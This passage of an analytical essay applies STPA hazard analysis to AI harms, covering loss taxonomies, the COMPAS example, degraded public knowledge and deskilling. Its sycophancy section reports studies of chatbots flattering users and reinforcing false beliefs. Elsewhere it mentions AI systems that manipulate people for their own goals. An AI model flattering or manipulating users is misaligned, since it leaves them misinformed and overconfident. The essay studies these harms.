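The storyboarding case drew on interviews with eight people and a workshop with fifteen, including developers of image generators and artists who use them. Part of the analysis considers a filmmaker who uses a generator to plan a client's video, and one hazard is that the video spreads false and harmful information. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to degraded public knowledge. The supplement links the hazard to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. Viewers are named as stakeholders, but being misled is not listed as a loss. A design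 team using this list would have more reason to prevent false content that embarrasses the filmmaker than false content that nobody traces back. The omission probably reflects who supplied the values: artists, software engineers and staff responsible for AI ethics.

### A vendor's reputation and a defendant's claim to justice

PHASE also includes a teaching example about COMPAS, software from the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges see the score. The example lists four losses:

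1. loss of reputation (for Northpointe)
2. loss of justice
3. loss of credibility for the judge
4. loss of privacy.

The numbers in the example are labels, not a ranking, so listing the vendor's reputation before justice doesn't give it priority. Including it is legitimate because the vendor, Northpointe, is a stakeholder, and a company that sees its own interests on the list has more reason to take part. If the entry were left out, the company would still care about its reputation, but that motive would be harder to see when it argues about a design.

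Of the eight hazards in their COMPAS example, Rismani and colleagues connect six to justice and four to the reputation of the vendor, Northpointe. Three hazards are in both groups: poor data, inaccurate predictions, and developers who do not understand how the model makes them. A vendor that fixed any of these three to protect its reputation would also help defendants. But Rismani and colleagues connect the omission of some racial groups from the data only to justice and the judge's credibility, not to Northpointe's reputation. This is surprising, because COMPAS became notorious through a 2016 ProPublica investigation into racial bias.

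The interests diverge further when someone proposes a constraint such as "Northpointe publishes its error rates by race". Publication would help a defendant challenge a score but could embarrass the company. The list gives the defendant's loss and the company's loss equal standing, so an analyst cannot use it to decide which should take priority.

The wording makes this harder than it needs to be because, unlike reputation and credibility, "loss of justice" doesn't identify who suffers the loss. None of the four losses mentions the defendant. A defendant could claim a loss of justice if a score that is too high leads to a longer sentence, while a future victim could claim one if a score that is too low leads to an early release. Listing "a defendant spends longer in prison because of a wrong score" and "someone is attacked by a person released because of a wrong score" as separate losses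 would reveal that conflict before anyone adjusts the software.

### Where the taxonomies put the three test cases

PHASE relies mainly on one taxonomy. A different one would prompt a different list of losses, partly because taxonomies classify different things. Shelby and colleagues classify harms, which they describe as adverse lived experiences. A 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sorts the risks of language models into six areas.

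Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere (2024) started from those six areas in *The AI Risk Repository* and revised them until they could cover risks from many other frameworks. The current version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One scheme sorts these into seven domains with 24 subdomains. A separate scheme sorts them by cause: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

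In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

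| Source | What it classifies | Degraded public knowledge | Eroded skills | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Harms | Societal: information harms | Societal: deskilling, as an economic harm | Interpersonal: damage to well-being |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Risks of language models | Misinformation harms | No area of its own | Human-computer interaction harms |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks, with causes sorted separately | "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" | Mainly loss of human agency and autonomy | Five subdomains |
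| OECD | Incidents | Harm to communities, arguably | No obvious place | Only through a listed harm, such as damage to health |

Degraded public knowledge fits most clearly into the harm taxonomies, though their descriptions focus on false or one-sided content. The harm would be harder to classify if people read only accurate summaries and gradually stopped checking anything.

The taxonomies cover the loss of skills less well. Shelby and colleagues list deskilling with unemployment and the devaluing of labour, which fits a radiographer whose skills decline at work better than a pupil who never learned to write and has no job to lose. Slattery and colleagues come closer to the pupil's case when they describe people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" after delegating decisions to AI. But they put reduced appreciation of human skills in another domain, so an analyst who searches for "skills" may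 find only that lesser concern.

Five of the 24 subdomain descriptions mention manipulation. The manipulator is a propagandist in one, a swindler in another, someone exploiting a user's trust in a chatbot in a third, and an AI system pursuing its own goals in a fourth. The fifth covers the capability to manipulate, whoever uses it. These distinctions help an analyst look for hazards, since different manipulators call for different safeguards. They help less with identifying losses, because the person deceived may lose the same thing each time.

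All three cases fall under interpersonal or societal harms, the two least settled categories in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. For representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, the researchers found 14, 11 and 10 distinct labels in the literature, and they could mostly adopt terms that others already shared. They found 66 labels for interpersonal harms and 68 for societal harms, and these two categories took shape only as they sorted the labels. An analyst working on diffuse or contested harms should therefore expect to write more of the wording themselves.

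### Narrower definitions in law and engineering

Standards bodies and legislators define harm more narrowly. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to cover safety in technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Only two of the fourteen losses in the PHASE table clearly meet that definition: the death or injury of the infant and that of the diabetic patient.

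The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes somewhat further. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

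The third item could cover the infants' privacy, and in a European court it might cover a COMPAS defendant's complaint. Lost creativity would not qualify, and a weakened ability to write would qualify only if someone could tie it to a breached obligation. The Act addresses manipulation separately, by banning certain practices.

These definitions are narrow because a company that discovers a serious incident involving a high-risk system must report it to the authorities, so it needs to be able to tell whether one has happened. The first step of a hazard analysis needs a broader list, because a loss missing from it may never receive a constraint. A developer who drafts only from Guide 51 will produce a list that hardly anyone disputes but that includes none of the three test cases.

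Legal definitions should still be included among the prompts, because a stakeholder who wants to list something the law already protects need not persuade the developer that it matters. The terms do need to be translated into those of STPA, though. For example, the OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, whether or not the system's designers can do anything about it. This would often be too broad to count as a hazard in STPA.

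### How taxonomies mislead

The same word can cover different losses. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which refers to a model leaking sensitive training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. A patient might accept one loss and refuse the other. PHASE also puts similar losses under different headings. It classes a physician's lost credibility as performance-related in the sepsis case but a judge's as an interpersonal harm in the COMPAS example. This inconsistency matters little if analysts use the categories only as prompts, but it would distort any count of the losses of each class that a system could cause.

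The taxonomy also lists some causes as harms, which is a more serious problem. Its 24 subdomains include governance failure, competition between developers and lack of transparency. A lack of transparency harms people only when it leads to something else, such as a refused benefit that the claimant cannot contest. An analyst can catch most of these entries by asking "and then who loses what?" If there is a sensible answer, it belongs on the loss list, and the original entry belongs among the hazards or scenarios.

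*Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, applied STPA to the risk scores that doctors and pharmacists in most US states see before they supply certain medicines. The drug monitoring programmes behind these scores exist largely to prevent addiction and fatal overdoses, but the researchers concluded that the scores were aimed at reducing drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Across the country, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, while the rate of overdose deaths rose. The timing does not prove that the scores caused deaths, but an analyst with "death by overdose" on the loss list would have had to investigate. If the list had included only "drug diversion", the analyst would have recorded a success.

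The way researchers build a taxonomy can exclude some harms. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that discussed the consequences of AI without specifying risks. When sorting risks by cause, they also set aside descriptions that were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Both decisions make sense for a database, but diffuse harms are often described in these ways. The database also doesn't record how long a harm takes to appear, which is the most important feature of delayed harms. It records only whether a risk arises before or after a system's release, so a wrong answer on the first day and a skill that has disappeared twenty years later both count as "post-deployment".

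A long taxonomy can also look complete. The 74 documents cover on average only eight of the 24 subdomains, which is a good reason to consult the combined version instead of any one of them. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the subdomains as a checklist and document how they address each one to show due diligence. But a company could address all 24 subdomains and still miss the harm that its own users suffer. Slattery and colleagues also write that the mapping reveals "safe harbors", where risks are well understood and manageable. That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the database does not record how likely or severe the risks are.

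Shelby and colleagues are more cautious, warning that their taxonomy can limit practitioners' imagination and divert attention from harms it leaves out. They also warn that it draws mainly on English-language research with a Western outlook. A simple precaution is to have stakeholders list their own losses before they see a taxonomy. Analysts can then use the taxonomy to look for gaps in that list, and will notice any entries that fit none of its categories.

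### The ten-loss limit

Drafting this way can produce a very long list. For the trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues named 20 stakeholders and, with help from GPT-4o, turned the stakeholders' values into 145 losses. Some are minor, such as "lack of personalization". The PHASE guideline recommends a much shorter final list, generally four to six losses and no more than ten.

The limit has a practical basis. PHASE's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three parts of the storyboarding analysis, with only six losses to consider. Software has since weakened this argument for a short list. Hong and colleagues had the model derive 1,159 hazards from their 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. But the long list only postponed the selection, because people still had to judge which hazards deserved a safeguard. The researchers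 designed safeguards for three: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not design one for sending hikers into fragile habitats or dangerous conditions.

PHASE moves the selection of losses to the first step, which also brings forward the disagreement that open listing had avoided. When there are fifteen candidates for ten places, a vendor and a parent each need the other's entry dropped. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that formalising the losses requires agreement about which harms to prioritise. They also argue that an explicit list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. That holds only if the analysts keep a record of the rejected entries, and the published PHASE lists include only the losses that were selected.

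Diffuse, delayed and contested harms are likely to be dropped most often when the list is shortened. Everyone agrees on including loss of life, and a company will defend its money and reputation, so those losses are listed first. In the sepsis and insulin cases, one loss in four is sociotechnical. Analysts can make room by merging entries, but stakeholders then can't dispute them separately. If "loss of autonomy" covered both eroded skills and manipulation, for example, a stakeholder who accepted one and disputed the other would have no separate entry to challenge.

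A fairer way to shorten the list is to draft the hazards first and then look for losses that add no constraint. In the insulin case, analysts could drop both "loss of efficiency" and "loss of money" without declaring money unimportant. The dropped losses should stay in a longer register, since cost will matter again when someone compares two equally safe designs. If more than ten losses remain, the analysts can exceed the limit and spend the extra hours, or ask the stakeholders to choose which losses to keep and record who objected.

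## Stating a loss spread over many people: degraded public knowledge

Analysts shortening a loss list would cut "epistemic degradation" early, because nobody could say what would have to happen for it to have occurred. The phrase covers at least five different losses. People may hold more false beliefs, come up with less varied ideas, trust sources that don't deserve it, or get worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the newspapers and reference sites they rely on may weaken. These can happen separately, and one can improve while another worsens. If everybody in a country learned the right dose of paracetamol, there would be fewer false beliefs and less variety of opinion, but hardly anyone would list the reduced variety as a loss.

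### A false belief on a spacecraft's loss list

There is a precedent for putting a state of knowledge on a loss list, though an engineer may doubt that it belongs there. One of the seven losses for the icy-moon mission in Leveson's book is that later scientists mistake organisms from Earth for native ones. This loss consists entirely of a false belief. It involves no death or damage, and it could occur even if the first mission met all its goals.

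The engineers made this entry usable by tying it to a physical hazard, the contamination of the moon by organisms carried on the spacecraft. Designers can address that hazard by cleaning the hardware and inspecting it before launch, without having to control what later scientists think. The entry also specifies who would be mistaken, about what, and how the mistake would arise.

Agreeing on the loss was easier for the space mission than it would be for a chatbot. Whether an organism came from Earth has a definite answer, even if it is hard to find, and no stakeholder stood to gain from a wrong answer. The people who would bear the loss shared a profession with the mission's planners. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already obliged states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, so the engineers were not the first to raise the matter. Cleaning a spacecraft costs money but does not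 deprive the public of a service. By contrast, false beliefs about politics or medicine usually benefit somebody, and a chatbot that spreads some of them also answers many questions correctly.

The closest AI counterpart is a contaminated record. Suppose a historian in 2050 reads online comments from 2026 to learn what people thought, and mistakes chatbot comments for human opinions. A developer could write that loss in the same form as the mission's entry and address it by marking machine-written text.

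### Five entries in place of one

The other losses need the same treatment, plus an indicator and a baseline, which the spacecraft engineers did not need. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for a loss nobody can observe directly. A baseline is the value to compare the indicator with, ideally the value it would have had without the AI system.

| Loss | Who loses | Indicator | Baseline |
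|---|---|---|---|
| More people hold false beliefs on a named subject, such as vaccine safety | Those who act on the beliefs, and people who live with their decisions | Share of a random sample who answer fixed factual questions wrongly | The same questions before release, or in places without the product |
| Work on open-ended tasks contains fewer distinct ideas | Readers, employers and researchers who would have used the missing ideas | Number of distinct ideas in a pool of fixed size | An equal pool from people doing the same task without AI |
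| A reference site or newspaper loses the people who maintain it | Its readers, including those who meet its content through an AI system | Active editors or reporters; corrections per month | Similar sites, or editions in other languages, that the change did not reach |
| Users trust answers more than the answers deserve | Users, and anyone their decisions affect | How often users accept wrong answers, beside how often they accept right ones | The same figures for human advice or ordinary search |
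| People become worse at telling true claims from false | Those people, and whoever they pass claims on to | Share of true claims they accept minus share of false claims they accept, without AI help | Comparable people who use AI less |

The last row subtracts the share of false claims accepted from the share of true claims accepted. Someone who has stopped believing anything would look well protected if the test counted only false claims, but here they score zero because they reject every true claim too. Someone who accepts eight of ten true claims and three of ten false ones scores 0.5. Telling true claims from false ones is a skill, and may fade as slowly as other skills do.

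### Less diverse ideas

In laboratory experiments, people who work with AI produce more similar ideas than people who work without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated that diversity fell by 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but the estimate was based on only six results.

AI's effect on the diversity of people's work depends on which part of the work it does. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compares metaphors from native and non-native English speakers who worked alone, received metaphors from an AI system, or thought of their own and let the AI polish only the explanation. The study measures similarity by how close each metaphor lies to the centre of its pool. Among native speakers, average similarity was 0.421 for those who worked alone, 0.457 for those who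 received metaphors, and 0.426 for those who received only polish. When the explanations were included as well, the polished pool had also become more similar, so the AI had made the style more uniform but not the ideas.

Independent judges, who did not know which metaphors involved AI, gave higher creativity ratings on average to the work of people who received ideas from the AI. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the AI's ideas, even though the metaphors as a group become less varied. If an analyst asked these writers what they had lost, they would say that they had benefited.

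Results from outside the laboratory are mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often set a seed, an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel. That choice was already popular before chatbots, but it spread about three times faster after ChatGPT appeared. Variable names and routine commands also became more alike. On Burtch's main tests, the contestants' approaches to the problems did not. A further test found that approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code, though the link was about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle also rewards people for beating each other, so contestants have a reason to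 differ that people writing office memos lack.

Science may be narrowing too. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while AI adoption shrinks the range of research topics by 4.63%. Scientists choose whether to use AI, so some of these differences may reflect which people and fields adopted it. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes records of real GPT use in which diversity fell after some new versions came out and rose in other periods.

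Most of these studies use software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores two texts as similar when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that this can mislead badly. They rechecked an earlier study of Liu's, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit, unlike liberals', became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But conservatives' comments had been getting shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The software scored longer texts as more alike whatever they were about, so the comments seemed to grow more varied as they shrank, then suddenly more alike once they stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the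 effect remained. Once they controlled for length properly, the difference between the camps disappeared. In the corrected figures, the two camps grew more alike between 2019 and 2022 but stopped before ChatGPT came out.

A missing baseline can mislead just as much. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", and counted two answers as converging when their similarity passed a threshold such as 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt also passed 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers for comparison. Of the 750 AI-written metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues gathered, four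 in five compared it to a river, but this is evidence of lost diversity only if people would make that comparison less often.

An entry on diversity should therefore name an open-ended task and a pool size, and specify that human readers sort the ideas. An entry worded only as "texts become more similar" would allow a change in average length to count as a loss.

### Weaker reference sites

Visits to Wikipedia are easier to count than ideas. Google's AI Overviews, which put a machine-written answer above the search results, became standard for American users in May 2024 but not in the European Union before 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to compare search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, and visits to about 530,000 English articles with visits to their French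 versions. After May 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the drop among people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

A lost visit doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, since the reader may have found the same fact in the summary. Fewer readers could lead to fewer editors, and fewer editors to worse articles, but the evidence for these later effects is much weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost readers relative to other articles, but its evidence that they also lost edits was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of English Wikipedia, found an immediate fall in activity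 when ChatGPT came out. But it found no lasting change in the trend on pages where editors coordinate their work, beyond what changes in article editing would predict.

Activity fell on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as people asked AI instead. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

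Analysts should therefore list the loss of editors and use visits only as an early warning. A stakeholder might propose "English Wikipedia loses a tenth of its active editors within three years, compared with editions in languages that AI search has not reached". The choice of a tenth would need defending, but anyone could check whether the loss had happened.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how accurate AI advice could erode public knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge specific to the person deciding. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk they personally can bear. People usually learn both at once, and some of what they learn adds to the shared general knowledge. An AI system that gives accurate personal advice removes much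 of the reason to learn. Everyone makes better decisions at first, but people add less to general knowledge, so both people and AI later have less to draw on. If the AI is accurate enough and people reduce their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that summaries of the model often leave out the condition about effort. Where curiosity or professional norms keep people learning, collapse is unlikely. The model shows that collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how readily real people stop learning. That is enough for analysts to list a hazard in STPA, but not to set a threshold. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model in which replacing many specialised sources with a single global one makes people learn less well about at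 least one thing. Analysts could look for that hazard now by checking whether one assistant has displaced several specialist sites.

### Misplaced trust and false confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of three follow-up experiments, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and trusted their chatbot more.

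A company that tracked only customer satisfaction would see its figures improve as this loss grew. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar incentive against objectivity. Its participants gave an AI with an objective manner an average of 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the ordinary version. Two versions that the researchers had made sycophantic did not differ significantly in trust from the ordinary one.

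High trust is not a loss by itself, because some advisers deserve it. It is also hard to say what a trustworthy answer to a quarrel between friends would be. In one test, Cheng and colleagues compared models' answers with votes on a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51% of the cases where the forum had not. The researchers report similar results with other baselines, but a user could still fairly say that the forum was too harsh. An analyst can avoid this objection by measuring trust on questions with known answers.

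*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used such a question. In the study, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, an AI system gave another example. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, although the new example fits both the guess and the real rule. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% with random sets of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident.

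People in this experiment could end up with a false belief without hearing a false statement. Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to explain why. Let *h* be a possible rule, *d₀* the first example and *d₁* an example that the AI picks to fit the user's guess. If users take *d₁* for a fair sample of the world, their average belief in *h*, over all the guesses they might make, doesn't change: E[*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*)] = *p*(*h* | *d₀*). The group is therefore no closer to the truth than before the example arrived. Meanwhile, each person sees one guess confirmed again and again and becomes surer of it, which would mislead even someone perfectly rational.

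The experiment supports a narrower constraint than "the assistant must challenge its users". People found the rule more often when they were given examples that did not depend on their guess. Of those given examples chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4% of those given examples chosen to confirm it. Every participant worked with an AI system, so the results do not establish that people would have done better alone. The psychologist Peter Wason found in 1960 that people working alone also test mostly examples that fit their guess.

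*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on politics, a subject closer to public knowledge than everyday number puzzles. Among the 3,285 participants, short conversations with agreeable chatbots led to more extreme views and greater certainty. No one tried to persuade them, which separates this loss from one caused by deliberate persuasion.

### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

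These experiments could find effects in small groups because the effects were large and everyone had just used the AI. The average effect on a whole population is likely to be much smaller. To compare two groups of equal size, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

people in each, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a difference that really exists.

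| Difference (*d*) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

The live-chat experiment on sycophancy had about 400 people in each group, so it could reliably detect a difference of 0.2. Detecting an effect a tenth of that size would require a hundred times as many people.

A small average loss of public knowledge can still matter. Suppose adults take a 20-question quiz on public affairs, and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 questions. A fall of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.08 of a question per person, which no one would notice in themselves or their neighbours. In a country of 50 million adults, it adds up to 4 million more wrong answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the same fall moves about 0.8% of people, or 400,000, from above the old midpoint to below it. If a referendum depended on something those people no longer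 knew, the loss could decide a close result.

Mistakes from a shared source are also worse than the same number of scattered ones. Many errors cancel out when voters err independently, but not when the errors all lean the same way. Burtch gives the example of lenders who repeat the same distortion because they all rely on one model.

But multiplying by 50 million makes even a small effect look serious. People could also give 4 million more wrong answers because they had forgotten the names of a few film directors, and few would call that unacceptable. Anyone who proposes a threshold of 0.02 therefore has to explain what harm the wrong answers would do.

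They also have to say who will check it. Few universities could recruit 80,000 people, but the developer of a popular chatbot could give two randomly chosen groups of users slightly different versions and test both. At this scale, a small flaw in the study can produce the entire effect. In the 2-4-6 experiment, 16.1% of people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. Liu and Shu found that such problems remained even with six million Reddit comments.

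Comparing users with non-users would also miss any loss that comes through a shared source. If Wikipedia gets worse, it gets worse for both groups, so the comparison shows no difference. Researchers then have to compare whole countries or languages, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did. Their estimate is precise because it uses half a million articles, but it covers only three languages, so it would also include the effect of anything else that changed English Wikipedia alone from May 2024.

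### When no single system makes the difference

Even with a clear measurement, each developer could reply that the loss would have happened without its product. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a thousand torturers who each turned up one victim's pain in a thousand steps, each too small to feel. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that adds one such step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

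Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that no such special principle is needed. If a thousand steps lead from comfort to agony, at some step the victim must start to report feeling worse. Any torturer might be the one who supplies that step, so each act carries a risk of real harm, and that risk is enough to condemn it. Julia Nefsky answered in 2012 that there may be no such step, because "worse" can be vague in the same way as "heap", and no single grain turns a few grains into a heap.

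Some harms to public knowledge have a sharp threshold, and others seem not to. Elections fit Kagan's account, since the result changes at some number of misinformed voters. A gradual narrowing of ideas looks more like Nefsky's cases, because nobody could identify one additional chatbot that made a culture dull.

An analyst using STPA does not need to settle this argument. In STPA, the analyst assumes worst-case outside conditions, which for any one developer include the behavior of rival products. A small company can therefore list "The assistant answers from reference sites without sending them readers or support" as a hazard, on the assumption that all its competitors do the same.

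But under that assumption the loss might occur even if the small company behaved perfectly, so a correct constraint would protect nobody. Leveson's solution for engineering is to analyse the larger system first. Whoever is in charge of that system controls the larger hazards and passes requirements down to the designers of each part, who are responsible for what they can control and what they have been assigned. The icy-moon mission was already part of such an arrangement. Another of its seven losses was causing another mission to fail, for instance by overusing the shared network of antennas that spacecraft need to send data to Earth. Public knowledge has no equivalent of that network's manager, who can ration access to the antennas.

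### Limits and shares, as in pollution control

Water regulators have dealt with harm from many small sources for decades. Under the US Clean Water Act, they work out how much of a pollutant a river or bay can take while still meeting its quality standards, divide that total among the sources and hold back a margin of safety. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay to 185.9 million pounds a year and divided it among six states and the District of Columbia. A town cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own sewage makes no difference, and nobody has to trace dead fish to a particular source of nitrogen.

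Something similar could work for reference sites. A regulator might decide that AI answers may reduce the sites' search visits by no more than 5%, then divide that allowance among AI companies according to how many answers each draws from the sites. A company that exceeded its share could add more prominent links or pay towards the sites' upkeep. Visits and money are both easy to count, and lost visits are largely interchangeable.

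A pound of nitrogen does about the same damage whichever farm it comes from, but false beliefs have no common unit that would let us add a mistake about a drug dose to a mistake about a singer's birthday. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs were false before counting them. A water inspector can measure nitrogen without taking sides in an argument, but an official who decided what counted as false would gain power over what people may say. Many voters would find that loss worse than the one the official was meant to prevent.

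A limit on lost diversity of ideas cannot be divided among companies, because one chatbot's effect on that diversity depends on how much its suggestions resemble those of other chatbots. A company could exceed its share of the limit without changing its own chatbot if a rival copied it.

The greatest difference is that a factory can usually reduce its waste and go on making its product. In the knowledge-collapse model, the damage comes from accurate advice, which is what users want. The MIT Stone Center derives a two-phase policy from this, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that public knowledge can recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Under such a cap, a parent asking about a sick child would get a worse answer than the system could have given, so that other people would keep studying. That parent could reasonably add "a user comes to harm because the developer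 made the advice less accurate on purpose" to the same loss list.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found a remedy that harms no one in this way. In their model, pooling people's knowledge more effectively always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. A developer could turn this into a safety constraint without waiting for a regulator. Under that constraint, when users correct the assistant on a matter of public fact and agree to share the correction, the developer must send it to the editors of the relevant reference site.

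## Stating a loss that appears late: eroded skills

"Deskilling", the usual term for the harm AI may do to people's abilities, covers three losses that need separate entries on a loss list. A trained person's skill may decline, a learner may never acquire the skill, or a whole organisation or profession may come to depend on a tool, so that its members can no longer do or check the work when the tool fails.

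Any of these can happen without the others. If a hospital's experienced radiologists all retire and their successors all learned with AI, nobody's skill has declined, but the hospital may be unable to read scans during an AI outage. If one radiologist's skill fades, the hospital does not depend on AI while capable colleagues are on duty. The remedies also differ, since a refresher course is of little use to someone who never learned the task.

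| Loss | Who bears it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Decline: an experienced worker does the task worse without the tool than before | The worker, and anyone served while the tool is off | The same person's unaided results before the tool arrived |
| Missed learning: a learner finishes training unable to do the task unaided | The learner, and later employers and clients | Learners at the same stage who trained without the tool |
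| Dependence: an organisation or profession cannot do or check the work when the tool fails | Everyone who relies on the work | Results on planned days without the tool, against a minimum standard |

### Trained people who get worse

The best-known evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for growths, such as adenomas, that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. For a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and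 22.4% of 648 after. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspects that workload explains some of it. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more.

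It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or attention. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 354 people solved fractions, some with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, its users did worse on the next three problems and were less persistent. People do not forget fractions in one sitting, so at least part of this effect must be a loss of effort. A hospital with the same problem would need to change how its doctors work, and retraining them might achieve nothing.

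A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, 28.3% of colonoscopies revealed a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before the AI period and 27.2% did afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' rates before and after the AI period were almost the same.

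The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Their figures are also consistent with a real loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

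The entry on a loss list therefore has to specify when the doctor is tested. One version might be "an endoscopist's unaided detection rate, during months of routine AI use, falls more than three percentage points below that doctor's own rate before AI". This is the version that matters to a patient whose appointment falls when the system is down. The Polish study tested for this loss, but the Norwegian trial did not.

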